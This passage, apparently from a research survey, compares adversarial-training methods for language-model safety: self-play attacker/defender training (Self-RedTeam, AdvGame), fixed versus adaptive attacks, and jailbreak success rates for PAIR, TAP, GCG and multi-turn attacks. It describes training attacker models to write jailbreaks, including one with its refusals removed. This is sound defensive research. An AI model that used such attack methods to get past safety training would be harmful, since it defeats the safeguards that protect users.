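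This is only modest evidence, however, because these prompts transferred badly in general. Those from the undefended Zephyr succeeded on 25.0% of requests to an undefended Llama 3, no more than the plain requests did. Reversals also occurred with attacks that use no gradients. PAIR prompts written for the embedding-trained model succeeded against R2D2 20.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for those written for R2D2. The difference is five requests, well within PAIR's variation between runs.

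Another experiment used training attacks computed only on the original model, whose parameters stayed fixed. This fully decoupled the attacks from the model being trained, as the fixed source models do in ensemble adversarial training. Robustness got worse, with the any-attack rate rising from 15.0% to 25.0% on Zephyr, which could be chance, and from 25.0% to 55.0% on Llama 3, which probably isn't. If the model being trained had mainly been weakening the attacks computed on it, using a fixed source model should have helped. Evidently, attacks that adapted to the model as it changed were more useful for training than attacks it could not influence.

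### Attackers that learn alongside the model

A training program can also use a second language model as the attacker and train it to write better jailbreaks. The attack then depends only on the defender's answers, not on its gradients.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers it as the defender. A separate classifier labels the request and the answer, and reinforcement learning rewards one role for outcomes that it penalizes in the other. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

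They prove that if the game between the two roles reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender can get a reward of zero by always refusing, so its reward at equilibrium cannot be negative. If any prompt produced an unsafe answer, which has a negative reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt and make the defender's reward negative. The guarantee therefore requires an attacker that would find any such prompt, just as the image guarantee requires the true inner maximum, and real training approximates both.

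When the attacker and defender share weights, every update to the defender also changes the attacker. Each role's reward applies only to the text written in that role, and the attacker's text earns more when it succeeds, so no update rewards the model for attacking badly. But a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to keep the weights separate. They found that the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusals removed.

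The attacks in Self-RedTeam stayed varied under self-play, with no tactic exceeding 30%. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues instead trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. They also trained a defender only on fixed attacks. It soon refused nearly all of those but did worse on most other tests. The cause must be the limited coverage of the training attacks, because the model could not alter them.

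Adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. These prompts were fairly close to the training material, which included plain requests from the same collection. On another set of jailbreaks, the success rate was about 10% after either kind of training. An attack that spreads its request over several turns of conversation still succeeded 62–80% of the time against three models trained with self-play, compared with 76–88% before that training. Self-RedTeam's game has only one turn, so this weakness probably also reflects narrow coverage of attacks in training.

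Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, gives the attacker and the defender separate weights and updates both after each batch. The defender's updates cannot change the attacker directly, but the two still influence each other because the attacker learns from the defender's answers. The attacker is rewarded when the defender gives a helpful answer to a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Rewarding it for any failure by the defender would have let it earn rewards by making the defender produce gibberish.

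The table shows success rates on Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame's attacker had ten attempts per request.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

These results separate the two explanations better than most results do. The attacker still succeeded on 55.6% of requests to the original model, so training had not made it generally weak. It also did at least as well against its own defender as PAIR and TAP, which adapt their prompts to the target and were not part of training. GCG did more than twice as well as the training attacker, but its prompts are meaningless strings, which Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out. The defender's remaining weakness is therefore mostly to kinds of attack that training did not cover. A stricter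 test would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it from scratch. If the new attacker did much better, the old one had stopped finding weaknesses it could have found.

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards, judges and training algorithm as well as its separate weights, so its lead is not evidence that separate weights are much better. The closest comparison to Self-RedTeam is a version of AdvGame with a similar reinforcement-learning algorithm. On HarmBench's prepared jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time against that version, 16.8% against Self-RedTeam and 4.7% against the standard AdvGame. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 22.3%, 41.1% and 8.5%. Separate weights may explain part of the WildJailbreak gap between that version and Self-RedTeam, but the two also differ in whether the attacker's reward is the reverse of the defender's.

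Paulus and colleagues also tried an attacker that learned only the required output format, not how to attack better. With this attacker, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Training against an attacker that improves helps, though a static one provides much of the benefit.

AdvGame normally generates its training prompts and answers with running averages of the two models' weights. Using the current weights instead had a larger effect, raising the rates to 19.9% and 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to each other's latest changes. The averaged attacker still adapts to the defender, but slowly, so a single update changes it little.
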